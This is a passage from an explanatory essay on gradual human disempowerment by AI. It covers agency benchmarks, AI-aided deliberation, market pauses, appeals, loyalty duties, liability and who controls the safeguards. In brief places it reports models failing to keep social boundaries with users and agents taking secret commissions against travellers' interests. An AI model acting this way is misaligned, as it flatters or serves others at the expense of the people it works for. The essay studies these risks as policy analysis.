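Newer models weren't always better. The four latest, including GPT-5, scored 62–81% on asking clarifying questions, while many older ones scored below 10%. But Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on keeping social boundaries, such as declining to be someone's boyfriend, while Claude 4 models scored only 12–24%. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but scored lowest on respecting unusual values.

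When 468 people graded some of the same answers, they often disagreed, and the grading model came closer to their average than a typical person did. But people can dispute what counts as supporting agency. An experienced user, for example, may find clarifying questions a nuisance. The test also covers only single messages, while reliance builds up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

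### Helping people choose goals together

Measurement can warn people that they are losing control, but to keep it they need all four things that Chin and colleagues say control requires, beginning with a way to set goals. AI can help large groups set goals by finding statements that most members accept. The Decoder reports that Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including better democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests.

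The best-known trial tested the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The machine drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions to pick one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the machine revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The mediators were ordinary participants, so skilled professionals might have done better.

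Later projects have involved whole communities. In early 2025, about 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's. Software from Jigsaw, a part of Google, helped sort and summarise about 4,000 ideas, far more than a town meeting could handle. The results were only advice to local leaders.

Deliberation takes people's time, and whoever runs the software gains some control over the agenda, since a summary can leave out an inconvenient idea. Publishing all the original comments and having several models summarise them would make such omissions easier to detect. Competition is harder to deal with, because a government that consults its citizens for two months may fall behind one that decides in a day. Duvenaud points out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, and expects governments to keep such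 choices from voters whenever they feel they must not lose a race.

### Stopping, slowing down and appealing

People can keep control of a system that runs too fast for them by arranging in advance for it to pause, as the futures exchange did in 2010. American stock exchanges now pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. A market of AI agents could also pause when prices or spending change unusually sharply.

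Badly designed pauses can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before it shut. Regulators then dropped the rule. Pauses also prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so. If only one market pauses, traders may move to a competitor that stays open, so a regulator has to impose pauses on all competing markets.

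Staged delegation slows the handover of decisions to an AI by giving it more authority as its record improves, as in Utah's prescription pilot. To preserve control, authority also has to return to people when errors rise. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could go back to human decisions. That means paying people to practise skills they seldom use. One day of practice a month would take about 5% of their working time.

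There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Oberman's model suggests that a single test before deployment may not be enough, because reliance grows afterwards. Competition may also weaken the rules. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight but fail to deliver it, because oversight would put their country at a disadvantage.

A right to appeal to a person lets people correct individual decisions. Since 2018, European Union law has let people challenge many important decisions that a computer makes alone and demand that a human step in. A company may be able to avoid the rule by giving an employee nominal control over each decision.

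Appeals can work well, but few people make them. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

AI agents could file appeals for people who don't currently appeal, but this would put pressure on human reviewers. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims a year and each appeal takes an hour to review. If 1% of people appeal, one half-time reviewer can handle the work. If agents raise that to 40%, the insurer needs about 20 full-time reviewers. It would be tempted to let AI decide the appeals too, especially if its rivals did. Charging the insurer a fee for each decision it has to reverse would give it a reason to make better initial decisions.

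### Giving people more ways to respond

Public agents, such as the basic ones proposed by Krier and by Sharp and colleagues, would help more people respond capably when a landlord or an insurer uses AI against them. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, but trials of legal aid suggest what it might achieve. In a Massachusetts court, James Greiner and colleagues randomly offered tenants facing eviction either full representation by a lawyer or only limited help. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with a third of the others. A similar trial in another Massachusetts court found no clear difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the court and the kind of help.

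Providing 250 million adults with AI agents at $5 a month each would cost $15 billion a year. These agents would be much less useful in contests with firms if the firms kept buying better ones. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that could organise effective protests. He expects states to keep the strongest models for themselves.

People who are free to switch providers have another response when an agent serves them badly. A legal right to move data between agents would make switching easier, and telephone numbers are an encouraging precedent. In 1993, American firms gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then cut its margins on some business contracts, even for customers who might never have left.

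An agent's memory is harder to move than a telephone number. The memory may contain other people's private messages, and a rival's software may not interpret it the same way. Suppliers could also compete by adding features that work only with their own records. Switching helps least when all the suppliers build on the same model.

### Keeping agents loyal and owners in charge

An agent that takes secret commissions from hotels isn't aligned with the traveller who uses it. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data, and lawmakers could impose a similar duty on companies that supply agents. The supplier would have to put the user's interests first and disclose any conflict of interest.

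Financial advice provides some evidence that such duties change behaviour. In 2016 the US Department of Labor adopted a rule that made brokers put clients' interests first when advising on retirement savings. Mark Egan and colleagues found that sales of high-cost variable annuities, an investment that often paid brokers large commissions, fell by 52% after the department proposed the rule. But the industry fought it, and a court struck it down in 2018. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts similar resistance from companies that profit from replacing people.

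Compliance costs could also drive out small suppliers, and agents that are free to use might disappear if companies could no longer sell the agents' recommendations. Loyalty to each user doesn't protect everyone else, since two perfectly loyal advisers would still tell the two lenders to drop human review.

Identity and liability rules address harm to others by making someone responsible for each agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents disclose on whose authority they act. Courts can then make that person or company pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to supervise the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

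That case was easy because one company ran one chatbot. If agents from five companies together cause a loss, the victim may be unable to prove which was at fault. The law could let her recover the full amount from any of the companies and leave them to divide the bill. Each company would then have reason to be careful about which agents it dealt with. The rule could also discourage small firms from using agents. Reckless firms could undercut careful ones by operating through companies with no assets, unless the law required insurance for every agent, as it does for cars.

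Wider ownership of capital would align firms with more people's interests and replace some of the income they would lose if AI did their work. Alaska has tried a version of this since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades, from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no overall fall in employment as a result. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money.

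Shares that people own themselves would be harder to take away than a dividend that politicians set each year. Shares also carry votes, though small shareholders gain control only if they can combine them. Duvenaud also mentions Workshop Labs, which wants people to create and own digital copies of their expertise. A copy would stop earning its owner money once a general model could do the same work more cheaply.

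Duvenaud sees a political danger in any system where most people live on payments from a common fund. People who produce their own wealth can get richer without making others poorer, but when everyone depends on a fund of fixed size, each group gains by arguing that others deserve less. He compares them to baby birds competing for food. He concedes that they could also work together to demand a larger fund. Competition between countries could still shrink it, since a country that makes generous payments has less to invest in its AI industry than one that doesn't.

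### Who controls the safeguards

Many of these remedies need an authority strong enough to enforce rules on every competitor, and such an authority could itself become a threat. An office that can halt any agent could halt an opposition party's agents just before an election. A registry that links every agent to its owner would help fraud victims, but a government could also use it to find its critics. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, a dictator who decides everything would be a single decisive coalition, just as an AI in that position would be.

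A commenter on *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* goes further, judging every policy by whether it spreads or concentrates the power that comes from AI, and so reaches conclusions that many people worried about AI would reject. But spreading power doesn't solve every problem. If a thousand firms are polluting a river, giving each firm a better AI agent won't clean it. The residents need an authority that can stop all of them.

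The danger depends on how much discretion the authority has. An official who can ban an agent indefinitely without giving reasons gains a great deal of power, unlike an exchange that pauses trading for five seconds under a published rule. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by making emergency halts expire within hours unless a court extends them, and by requiring several independent bodies to hold identity records and release them only under a court order.

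These limits can delay an urgent halt, because a court may take a day to approve one that is needed within a minute. Allowing the halt first and reviewing it afterwards avoids the delay, but it protects people only if the court can punish misuse and the authority obeys. Competition can also weaken these limits. A government that fears falling behind a rival may claim it has no time for judges, just as a firm may claim it has no time for human review.
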